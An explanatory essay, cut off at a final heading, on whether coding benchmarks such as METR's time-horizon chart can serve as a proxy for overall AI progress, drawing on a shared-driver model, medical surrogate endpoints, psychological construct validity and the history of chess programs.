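# Can progress in one AI subfield serve as a proxy for AI progress overall?

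## What does it mean for one subfield to stand in for AI as a whole?

Artificial intelligence is a loose collection of fields that aim to get machines to do things that take people some intelligence, such as recognising images, playing games, steering robots, translating and writing software. Nobody has a direct measure of how fast AI as a whole is progressing. Forecasters therefore use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of one they can't, and they usually take it from a single part of AI. They relied on chess for decades, then on image recognition in the 2010s. They now rely mostly on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, and especially on these models' ability to write computer code.

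The best-known example is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the models of the leading AI companies. The chart plots each model's release date against its "time horizon", which is roughly the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every few months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported this as "AI is getting twice as good" about every seven months. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors follow the chart as closely as researchers do, and some people say, with only slight exaggeration, that it is holding up the global stock market. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), observes that the chart has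 convinced many people that AI overall is advancing exponentially.

On its reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in other domains METR found similar trends but time horizons of quite different lengths. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the technical report for stating its scope responsibly but accused METR of dropping the qualifications in its blog and tweets, so that a result about software became a result about "AI". Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes much further, arguing that the measurements reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

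Whether it is legitimate to generalize from software to AI as a whole depends on what "AI progress" means and what the number will be used for.

### Subfields, task domains and technology families

A subfield is a part of AI defined by its kind of task, such as computer vision, robotics or game-playing. A task domain is the range of tasks that a particular test draws on, and it is nearly always narrower than a subfield. "Coding" can refer to the subfield of getting machines to write software or to the programming problems in a particular test. METR's problems are self-contained, come with full instructions and have a result that a program can check, so they leave out much of what programmers do. A technology family, such as large language models, is a set of systems that share a basic method.

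In the chess era, AI systems mostly fit within one subfield. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, only played chess, so its strength reflected progress in chess programs. A language model that writes code can also draft a contract, solve an equation and describe a photograph, so a rise in its coding score is ambiguous. The developer may have improved the model in general, in which case other subfields should benefit too, or may have trained it heavily on code. There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which works best where a computer can check the answer.

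"Language models are improving" is a broader claim than "coding is improving" but a narrower one than "AI is improving", because AI also includes systems such as chess engines, which gain nothing from better language models.

### Four meanings of overall progress

People who talk about AI progress overall may mean average ability, measured by scoring systems on a great many tasks and taking the mean. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a similar approach. It merges many tests into one number, but as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the unit of that number is hard to interpret. Others count the tasks on which machines have reached human level. Neither figure is much help to someone who wants to know when AI could run a laboratory unaided, because a single missing skill could prevent it. For that person, progress means ability on the necessary skill that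 AI is slowest to acquire. An economist will ask about effects on work and output, which also depend on how many hours each task takes up and whether firms hand the tasks over to AI.

The following numbers are invented. A firm runs projects that take 100 hours of human work. Human level is a score of 80 on every task, and the firm hands a task to the AI system once the system reaches that level on it.

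| Task | Hours per project | Score in January | Score in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 15 | 50 | 90 |
| Solving mathematical problems | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| Summarising documents | 10 | 82 | 95 |
| Choosing what to work on | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| Negotiating with clients | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The average score rises 50%, from 40 to 60, and the number of tasks at human level rises from one to three. The slowest skill does not improve. The human hours left in each project fall 22%, from 90 to 70, which a firm would notice but which is not revolutionary. Someone who looked only at the coding row would have concluded that AI made spectacular progress that year.

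Real figures from 2026 show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's coding agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) doubled from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. But the breakdown by kind of work ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the process. One task in METR's autumn tests was to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

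In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. His evidence covers only a few months and includes little about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. Naam and the enthusiasts could still agree on every measurement, because AI can improve quickly on benchmarks and much more slowly at real work in the same year.

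### Benchmarks, saturation and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, the scores no longer separate them, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. They then write a harder one, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that because benchmarks are replaced every couple of years, forecasters have no long-term trend to extend. They also can't use the trend in one subfield to predict progress in another. Someone who studied speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the speech scores of 2015 but had no way to foresee the rapid progress in reading comprehension after 2016.

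METR puts tasks of very different difficulty on a common scale, the time a skilled human needs to complete them. The tasks range from single steps that take about a second to research problems that take a working day or more. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to make timed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version released in January 2026, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

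The curve is a logistic one. Write *p* for the probability that the model completes a task, *t* for the task's human time and *h* for the model's 50% time horizon. Then

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%, which defines *h*. The positive slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian write the same model as α − β log₂ *t*, where α = β log₂ *h*.

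If β = 0.6 and a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, each doubling of the task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, which divides the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. On an eight-hour task the odds are 1 to 1.8, so the model succeeds about 35% of the time. It succeeds about 23% of the time on a sixteen-hour task and 77% on a one-hour task. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon sharply. With the same slope, the model's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes and its 99% horizon is little more than a minute. This partly explains why METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

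Under the same formula, doubling the horizon from four hours to eight raises the success rate on a four-hour task from 50% to 65%. That is a real improvement, but few people would call it "twice as good".

METR lists other common misreadings of the horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Task length is based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who knows the codebase would be quicker. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

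This scale saturates too. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the method needs tasks the model fails, because failures set the upper limit on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had timed humans on only five of them, and it now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

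Writers usually summarise the trend as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, it grows in a year by a factor of 2^(365/*d*). For the whole period since 2019 METR gave a doubling time of 196.5 days in January 2026, and 365 divided by 196.5 is 1.86, so the horizon grew by a factor of 2^1.86, about 3.6, per year. For models since 2023 the doubling time was 130.8 days, which makes 6.9 a year, and for models since 2024 it was 88.6 days, which makes 17. The conversion magnifies differences: the doubling time fell by a little more than half and the yearly factor nearly quintupled. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so the decimals deserve no great respect.)

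### Four uses of a proxy

A proxy can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The least demanding purpose is ranking systems. A company choosing between two models needs to know which is better, but not by how much. In METR's January figures, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 121 minutes, GPT-5 had 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320. The ranking depends only on the order of these numbers, not the gaps between them. Coding can serve as a proxy for this purpose if models that are better at coding also tend to be better at other things. However, the ranking covers only systems that can attempt the tasks, which excludes chess engines and robot control software.

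Estimating a rate also requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They modeled a task's difficulty for AI as a flexible curve of the time it takes humans, instead of a straight line, and the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that a given multiple is the same achievement everywhere on the chart, though they don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. A forecaster who wants to estimate the speed of AI progress as a whole also needs to know how the speed of progress in coding relates to the speed in other subfields.

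Forecasting when an event will happen, such as the first AI system doing a month-long project alone, requires the rate of progress, the present level and the threshold at which the event happens. Errors in the present level have a fairly small effect on the date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's chart to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling the forecast date would move by about five months.

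Errors in the rate compound. When the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts in January 2026, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. That horizon would grow to about 17 hours by the end of the year at the doubling time since 2019, or about 77 hours at the doubling time since 2024. Her median forecast for the end of December was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. The threshold is a separate difficulty, and often the largest one for events outside software, since nobody knows which coding horizon would correspond to, say, a competent household robot.

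Detecting a change of phase, such as from steady growth to acceleration, is the hardest use of a proxy. It requires comparing two rates, and the newer rate rests on the few most recent models, whose scores are the noisiest. In April 2026 Lee judged that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that Anthropic computes from its models' benchmark scores. The interval excludes 1, so the pace on that index very probably did change. However, the index covers only one developer and one technology family, and outsiders can check only part of the case for acceleration. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside, and its *Independent Assessment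 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several plausible readings.

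## What must a subfield satisfy to be a usable proxy?

A trend in coding is evidence about robotics or translation only if these subfields share causes of progress. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because researchers in nearly every part of AI train models on similar chips. But each subfield also has its own causes of progress, such as the release of a large new collection of robot recordings or a company's decision to spend most of its budget on coding. A simple model can separate the two kinds of cause and show what a forecaster must know before generalising from one subfield to another.

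### A model with one shared driver

Let x_i(t) be the level of progress in subfield i at time t. Then

x_i(t) = a_i + b_i × g(t) + u_i(t)

Here g(t) is the shared driver, which combines whatever helps every subfield, such as computing power, general-purpose methods and money. b_i is subfield i's sensitivity to that driver, a_i is its starting level, and u_i(t) covers everything specific to it.

It is convenient to measure x in doublings, which means taking the base-2 logarithm of the quantity that grows. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, though on another scale the same data would have a different shape. Write r_i for the subfield's rate in doublings per year, r_g for the rate of the shared driver, and v_i for the rate at which the peculiar part changes. The model gives

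r_i = b_i × r_g + v_i

Now suppose a forecaster observes subfield A and wants to know about subfield B. Solving A's equation for r_g and putting the result into B's equation gives

r_B = (b_B / b_A) × (r_A − v_A) + v_B

The forecaster observes only r_A and must get the other quantities on the right-hand side from elsewhere. Someone who uses the doubling time in coding as the doubling time for AI in general implicitly assumes that both v terms are zero and that b_B / b_A is one.

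Nobody observes the shared driver g directly, and it has no natural unit. Doubling every value of g and halving every sensitivity b would leave all the predictions unchanged. Only the ratio of two subfields' sensitivities matters, and finding it requires a period in which researchers measured both subfields. A's curve alone also doesn't show how much of its slope comes from g.

The average across AI is easier to predict than any one subfield, because the peculiar terms partly cancel. If 25 equally weighted subfields have independent peculiar terms of similar size, the spread of their average is a fifth of the spread of each. Averaging doesn't help someone waiting for the slowest necessary skill, since one bad v is enough to hold that skill back.

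### Seven tests

A usable proxy needs reliable scores that still have room to rise. Researchers observe a score, not x_A itself, and a saturated benchmark makes progress look slower than it is. Random error also affects rates more than levels. If two readings a year apart each have a standard error of half a doubling, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. If the measured rate is three doublings a year, the true rate could then easily be 2.3 or 3.7.

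A and B must also share causes, which in the model means that both sensitivities are well above zero. If b_A is close to zero, nearly all of A's progress is specific to A, and the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in A becomes a large error in the estimate of B.

The relation must also be stable. In the model, b_A and b_B are constants, but a subfield's sensitivity to computing power can change when its researchers adopt a new method. A ratio estimated before the change is then out of date. Even if the ratio is stable, the forecaster needs to know its value to convert rates.

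Shared causes may also reach subfields at different times. To allow for this, we can replace g(t) with g(t − L_i), where L_i is the delay in subfield i. While the driver grows steadily, a delay lowers B's level but doesn't change its rate, so the delay isn't visible in the rates. It becomes visible when the driver speeds up, because A then accelerates before B does.

Special effort on A raises v_A. If developers collect data for A, hire specialists in A and train their models on A's problems, A's rate will exceed what the shared driver alone would have produced. The forecaster needs either a proxy that developers have not singled out in this way or an estimate of v_A to subtract from A's rate.

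Finally, the model should predict data that the forecaster held back when fitting it. As written, the model can fit any history, because u_i(t) can absorb every discrepancy. Held-back data can therefore test the model only if the forecaster first restricts u_i(t), for instance by requiring it to be small or to grow steadily. Holding back the most recent years is a harder test than holding back a random selection of systems, because a random selection leaves other systems from the same years in the fit, which then already reflects what the driver did in those years.

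The four uses of a proxy make different demands:

| Test | Ranking systems | Estimating a rate | Dating an event | Detecting a change of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, unsaturated scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with very small errors |
| Shared causes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable relation | Only at the time of comparison | Yes | Yes, until the event | Yes |
| Known conversion ratio | No | Yes | Yes | No, if it is positive and constant |
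| Known lead or lag | No | Only when the pace changes | Yes | Yes, to say when B will change |
| No special effort | None that favours one system | Yes, or a known amount | Yes, or a known amount | Yes, or a known amount |
| Success on held-back data | On other tasks | On later rates | On later levels and dates | On earlier changes of phase |

Ranking has few requirements because it involves no extrapolation over time, while dating requires everything in the table. The conversion ratio matters less than one might expect for detecting a change of phase, because if the shared driver accelerates, every subfield with a positive sensitivity to it also accelerates, other things equal. But a sudden burst of special effort in A produces the same bend in A's curve.

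### What happens when developers train for the proxy

In an invented example, subfield A doubles every four months and subfield B every twelve. Neither has had any special effort, so the ratio b_B / b_A is one third. Then A speeds up to a doubling every two months. The obvious inference is that B has also sped up twofold and now doubles every six months.

The inference is right if the shared driver caused the whole acceleration. Suppose instead that developers started training their systems specifically for A, which added three doublings a year to A's rate and nothing elsewhere. Then v_A is 3, the shared part of A's rate is still 3, and B still doubles once a year. The last column below shows how long B would take to grow eightfold (three doublings).

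| Cause of A's acceleration | Doublings of A per year | Doublings of B per year | B's doubling time | Time for B to grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared driver only | 6 | 2 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Half shared driver, half special effort | 6 | 1.5 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Special effort only | 6 | 1 | 12 months | 3 years |
| Special effort, with staff moved from B to A | 6 | 0.5 | 24 months | 6 years |

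In the last row, the loss of staff slows B by half a doubling a year, so v_B is −0.5. This happens just as the proxy speeds up. A's curve is the same in all four rows, so we couldn't distinguish them with any amount of data on A.

Data on B would eventually help. But if B takes a year to respond to the shared driver, special effort will seem to explain everything during that year. A forecaster who can't wait has to find out what the developers did.

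Special effort can also make the forecast too low. Suppose that one of A's original three doublings a year came from special effort. The true ratio of B's progress to A's progress from the shared driver is then one half, not one third. If the shared driver doubles its pace, A goes to five doublings a year and B to two. The forecaster divides five by three and expects only about 1.7 for B.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

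Medical statisticians face a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to die is slow and expensive, so researchers would like to measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call the outcome they care about the true endpoint and its replacement a surrogate endpoint. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a variable is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments affect it is also a valid test of whether they affect the true endpoint.

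Prentice turned this into two working conditions. Let T be the true endpoint, say death, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to time t, x the treatment, and λ the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive. The conditions are

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The first condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate history, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their risk of death, so the treatment's whole effect must show up in the surrogate. The second is that the surrogate must be related to the risk of death. Prentice also had to rule out treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly, leaving the average risk unchanged.

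Whether a variable qualifies therefore depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which can affect the heart by another route.

The classic failure of a proxy concerns irregular heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that heart-attack survivors with many extra beats had an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and they report that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took the drugs, although nobody had tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. Many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious, according to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers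 and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial went ahead anyway. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the conditions favored the surrogate. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Although the drugs improved the surrogate, they more than doubled the death rate.

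Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They describe several ways a surrogate can fail, and each has a counterpart in AI if we think of a treatment as a change in what developers do. The surrogate may lie outside the causal path, as a specialised chess program's strength is not on the path to progress in translation. The treatment may act only on the path that runs through the surrogate, as when training on programming exercises improves little except programming. It may work without affecting the surrogate, as a better robot hand would improve robotics without raising coding scores. Or it may have side effects, such as the loss of staff in the last row of the table above.

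Treatments that lower cholesterol don't all reduce deaths, so cholesterol alone is not enough to judge them by. Fleming and DeMets cite a review of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and various drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

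Applied to AI, Prentice's first condition would require that, once we know how much coding has improved, the cause of the improvement has no further bearing on progress elsewhere. In the shared-driver model, this means setting v_A and v_B to zero. The condition looks implausible for coding today, since general improvement and heavy training on code could raise coding scores by the same amount but affect robotics differently. Doctors prescribed the arrhythmia drugs for their effect on the surrogate, much as a developer might choose a training method for its effect on coding scores.

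Prentice's requirements may be too strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main one "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* describes his definition as sound but impractical for most trials. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that his working conditions are equivalent to the definition only for endpoints with two possible values. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that qualify. He pointed to a large trial that reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected fall in heart deaths, and suggested that the benefit might never be complete and might take a long time to arrive, which is the problem of an unknown lag.

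Prentice's standard is too lenient for forecasters in one respect. He chose to require only a qualitative link, an effect or no effect, because it is easier to apply. A surrogate that meets this standard could show that B is improving but not how fast.

Proxies are also harder to test in AI than in medicine. Doctors can randomly give half their patients a placebo and count the deaths, but nobody can rerun 2025 without the special effort on coding as a control. People also agree on what counts as a death, whereas "AI progress overall" has no agreed measure to check a proxy against, even afterwards.

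### Construct validity in psychology

Psychologists have long had to measure attributes, such as anxiety and intelligence, that nobody can observe directly and compare with a test score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a postulated attribute a construct and argued that a test of a construct gains credibility from a network of laws that connect it to things people can observe. If the theory of anxiety predicts that high scorers will sweat under threat of failure and that scores will be unrelated to social class, each confirmed prediction supports both the test and the theory.

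Their example of success is the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and they had reason to trust a column of mercury only because it roughly agreed with what they felt. But different observers got the same reading from it, and it revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as constant melting points. Eventually the thermometer replaced touch as the way to judge heat. An index of AI progress could likewise start by roughly agreeing with experts' impressions and later correct them. The shared-driver model is a sketch of the necessary network, but hardly any of its numbers are filled in.

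Cronbach and Meehl also help to define special effort, using a distinction by the psychologist Gulliksen. They consider pupils whose test scores rise after coaching. If the coaching also improves the pupils' schoolwork, the rise is genuine and the test is valid, but if it improves only their test-taking, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, heavy investment in coding doesn't harm the proxy to the extent that it improves other subfields in the usual proportion. That part of the investment belongs in g, and only the part that stays within coding belongs in v_A.

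They wanted validity stated as a matter of degree. Suppose a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity and 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which does not. Squaring these correlations suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36% of the reliable variation in the test and at most 84% (100% minus the 16% associated with arithmetic knowledge). Reporting this range, though it is wide, is more honest than calling the test valid.

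Correlations can mislead when the tests share a format. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree better than measures of different traits do. In one of their examples, an experiment on animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, which was about as high as each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48, so the wheel readings evidently reflected the method more than the drive.

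Coding and mathematics benchmarks often consist of short, self-contained problems that a computer can mark. Models that do well on both may have a broad ability, or may just be good at problems in that format. Researchers could test this by giving models both automatically marked problems and long, expert-judged projects in coding and in another field, such as law. If scores on the automatically marked coding problems correlated more strongly with scores on the automatically marked legal problems than with scores on the coding projects, that would suggest that models do well on both benchmarks partly because of the shared format.

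*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this tradition to scores from a public leaderboard. A standard psychological method extracted a dominant dimension that appears to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns's alternative treats size as a cause of ability and allows for measurement error. It predicted benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than models built only on scaling laws (regularities that link performance to size, data and computing power). Size is a plausible part of the shared driver, so a forecaster might accept the stand-in while developers keep improving models by making them bigger, though a psychologist would call it a defect because size is not an ability.

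The psychological analogy has limits. Psychologists can test thousands of people who grew up separately, whereas a handful of developers produce the leading AI models and borrow methods and data from one another. Psychologists also mostly compare people at a single point in time. Such evidence supports ranking, but two abilities can be correlated across models and still improve at very different rates.

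### Language models as a "representative use case"

Few writers explain why they let one part of AI stand for the rest, but Liang (2025) does in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*. The paper divides AI computing into seven layers, from chips at the bottom to applications at the top, and uses large language models to show how the layers developed. It calls these models a representative use case and not the sole definition of AI. Liang chose them because they are the most data-rich and visible example of how fast computing requirements have grown. He expects the architectural trends, such as linking many chips and using less precise numbers, to extend to other domains.

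Liang divides the development into three phases. In the first, developers improved models mainly by using more computing power for training. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took about 10^18 arithmetic operations to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra took nearly 10^26 in 2023. This is almost a hundred-millionfold increase, or a doubling about every five months. In the second phase, developers also let models compute for longer before answering, which may take hundreds of times more computation even for simple reasoning in text. In the third, development extends beyond single models to groups of cooperating agents and to "physical AI", meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the world.

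As a measure of computing, the choice does well on the first test because counts of operations have no ceiling, although the totals are rough. The case for shared causes is also decent, since the same chips and clusters serve many subfields, and networks can process pieces of images and sound in much the same way as pieces of text. Liang's trend starts with an image-recognition system, so it already crosses a boundary between subfields.

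Stability is more doubtful because the source of progress may change between phases. If progress came from training in the first phase and increasingly from longer computation at the time of use in the second, then a ratio between training compute and ability from the first phase will be misleading in the second. Liang also gives reasons to expect robotics to respond differently in the third phase. Picking up a cup involves touch, grip and balance, which video doesn't convey, and simulations remain approximations. Mature physical AI comes last, but the phases include no conversion ratio or lag in years. They also aren't a model fitted to data, so there are no predictions to test against held-out results.

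The choice of large language models does worst on special effort. Liang describes a global race to build them and picks them partly because their computing needs grew so conspicuously. Choosing a subfield for its conspicuous growth biases the proxy. If ten subfields were equally sensitive to the shared driver and differed only in their peculiar terms, v, the fastest-growing one would have the largest v and would overstate the growth of the other nine.

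Language models are still a reasonable illustration for the paper's purpose, which is to explain how computing systems for AI are built. But a forecaster who wanted a rate for robotics would need the conversion ratio, the lag and an estimate of how much of the growth was specific to language models.

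## How well did chess, image recognition and other early stand-ins predict the rest of AI?

Older proxies for AI progress are easier to judge than current ones, because the years they were supposed to predict are over. Nobody can yet check how well today's coding scores predict progress in robotics, for example. Chess, image recognition and the board game Go were each once the favourite measure of AI. Forecasters have also made predictions with specific dates for many fields at once, which allow a rougher but less selective test.

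### Chess

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made a modest case for chess in *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950). He thought the problem unimportant in itself and took it up to develop techniques for more practical uses. He chose chess because its rules and goal are exact, it is hard but not hopeless, and a match against a person measures a machine's ability "in this type of reasoning". Others soon dropped the qualification about the type of reasoning. Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), a history of the subject, quotes the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who claimed in 1973 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

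By then researchers were comparing chess to Drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity in general because it is cheap and multiplies fast. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, credited the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to placate physicists annoyed at how much computer time he spent on chess. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) dates the remark to "probably" 1966, but McCarthy's later review, *AI as Sport* (1997), gives 1965, as does Ensmenger. Simon was the first to put the comparison in print, in 1973.

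The boldest forecast came earlier, in a 1957 lecture that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and that was printed in 1958. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. After that, he and Newell expected the range of problems machines could handle to grow rapidly until it matched that of the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, which show how little evidence the forecast rested on. Simon and Newell had a program that proved theorems, and they knew of one that designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers and a few that had mastered the rudiments of chess. They admitted that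 such examples were still very few, but inferred from these first steps in several subfields that machines would soon match human ability in all of them.

Chess took forty years instead of the ten Simon had predicted. On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the last game of a six-game match. In an e-mail exchange with Rapaport the following year, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is defensible if the point was to say what computers would eventually do, but the chess prediction failed as a dated forecast, and Deep Blue could do nothing else on his list.

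Deep Blue's method explains why. A chess program builds a tree of possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. The complete tree for a typical game has more than 10^130 branches, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached, for example by counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each player will choose the best move. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

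Suppose White is considering two moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions worth 0 and +1 to White. After the second, they lead to positions worth −2 and +3. Black would pick the 0 in one case and the −2 in the other, so White should play the first move. A program that has examined the first move can drop the second as soon as it finds the −2, without looking at the +3. This shortcut, alpha–beta pruning, saves a great deal of work and doesn't change the answer.

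A chess program needs much knowledge of chess only to score positions, and its speed makes up for what it lacks. Deep Blue had 480 custom chips, examined 200 million positions a second and looked six to eight moves ahead on average, according to Ensmenger. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) gives the human champion's rate as two positions a second.

Shannon had described this kind of search in 1950 but expected it to play slowly and weakly. He preferred programs that would consider only a few promising moves, as people do. According to Ensmenger, the search method took over because it was easy to program, tolerated mistakes, and got stronger with every faster computer without needing any new ideas. After minimax programs won the computer championships of the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the alternatives. Chess also had ratings, tournaments and, from 1980, a $100,000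 prize for the first program to beat the world champion. Chess researchers could therefore show steady progress at a time when a critical British report had led to cuts in AI funding and language researchers had nothing comparable to show. Ensmenger argues that this success distracted the field from methods that would have been useful elsewhere, and that people lost interest in computer chess even as the programs got much better.

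McCarthy made a similar complaint a month after Deep Blue's victory. He wrote that if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing, there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Early programs had imitated human players by discarding unpromising moves without analysing them and by rejecting moves that resembled ones already found to be bad, and he regretted that programmers had given up both habits. People also divide the board into regions and think about each separately, which the programs of 1997 couldn't do. McCarthy suggested that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as usual, while the programs couldn't search deeply. He wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, so that programmers would again need better ideas.

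In the shared-driver model, chess was a poor proxy even though its progress depended on computing power, the obvious candidate for a shared cause. Ensmenger points out that not every approach to AI improved automatically with faster hardware, and that many other areas of AI failed to develop while chess programs advanced. This suggests that b_A was high and that b_B was much lower in those areas, so even a perfectly measured chess curve was weak evidence of progress in them. Special effort made chess a worse proxy still, since chips designed to generate and score chess moves belong entirely in v_A. Chess easily passed only one test, the reliability of its scores, which was a large part of its attraction.

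Ensmenger's further claim, that chess held back the rest of AI, is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with other problems. Schaeffer, who wrote game programs himself, called work on computer games one of the most successful and visible results of AI research. He may well be right, but that success can still be a bad predictor of progress in the rest of AI.

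### The AI effect

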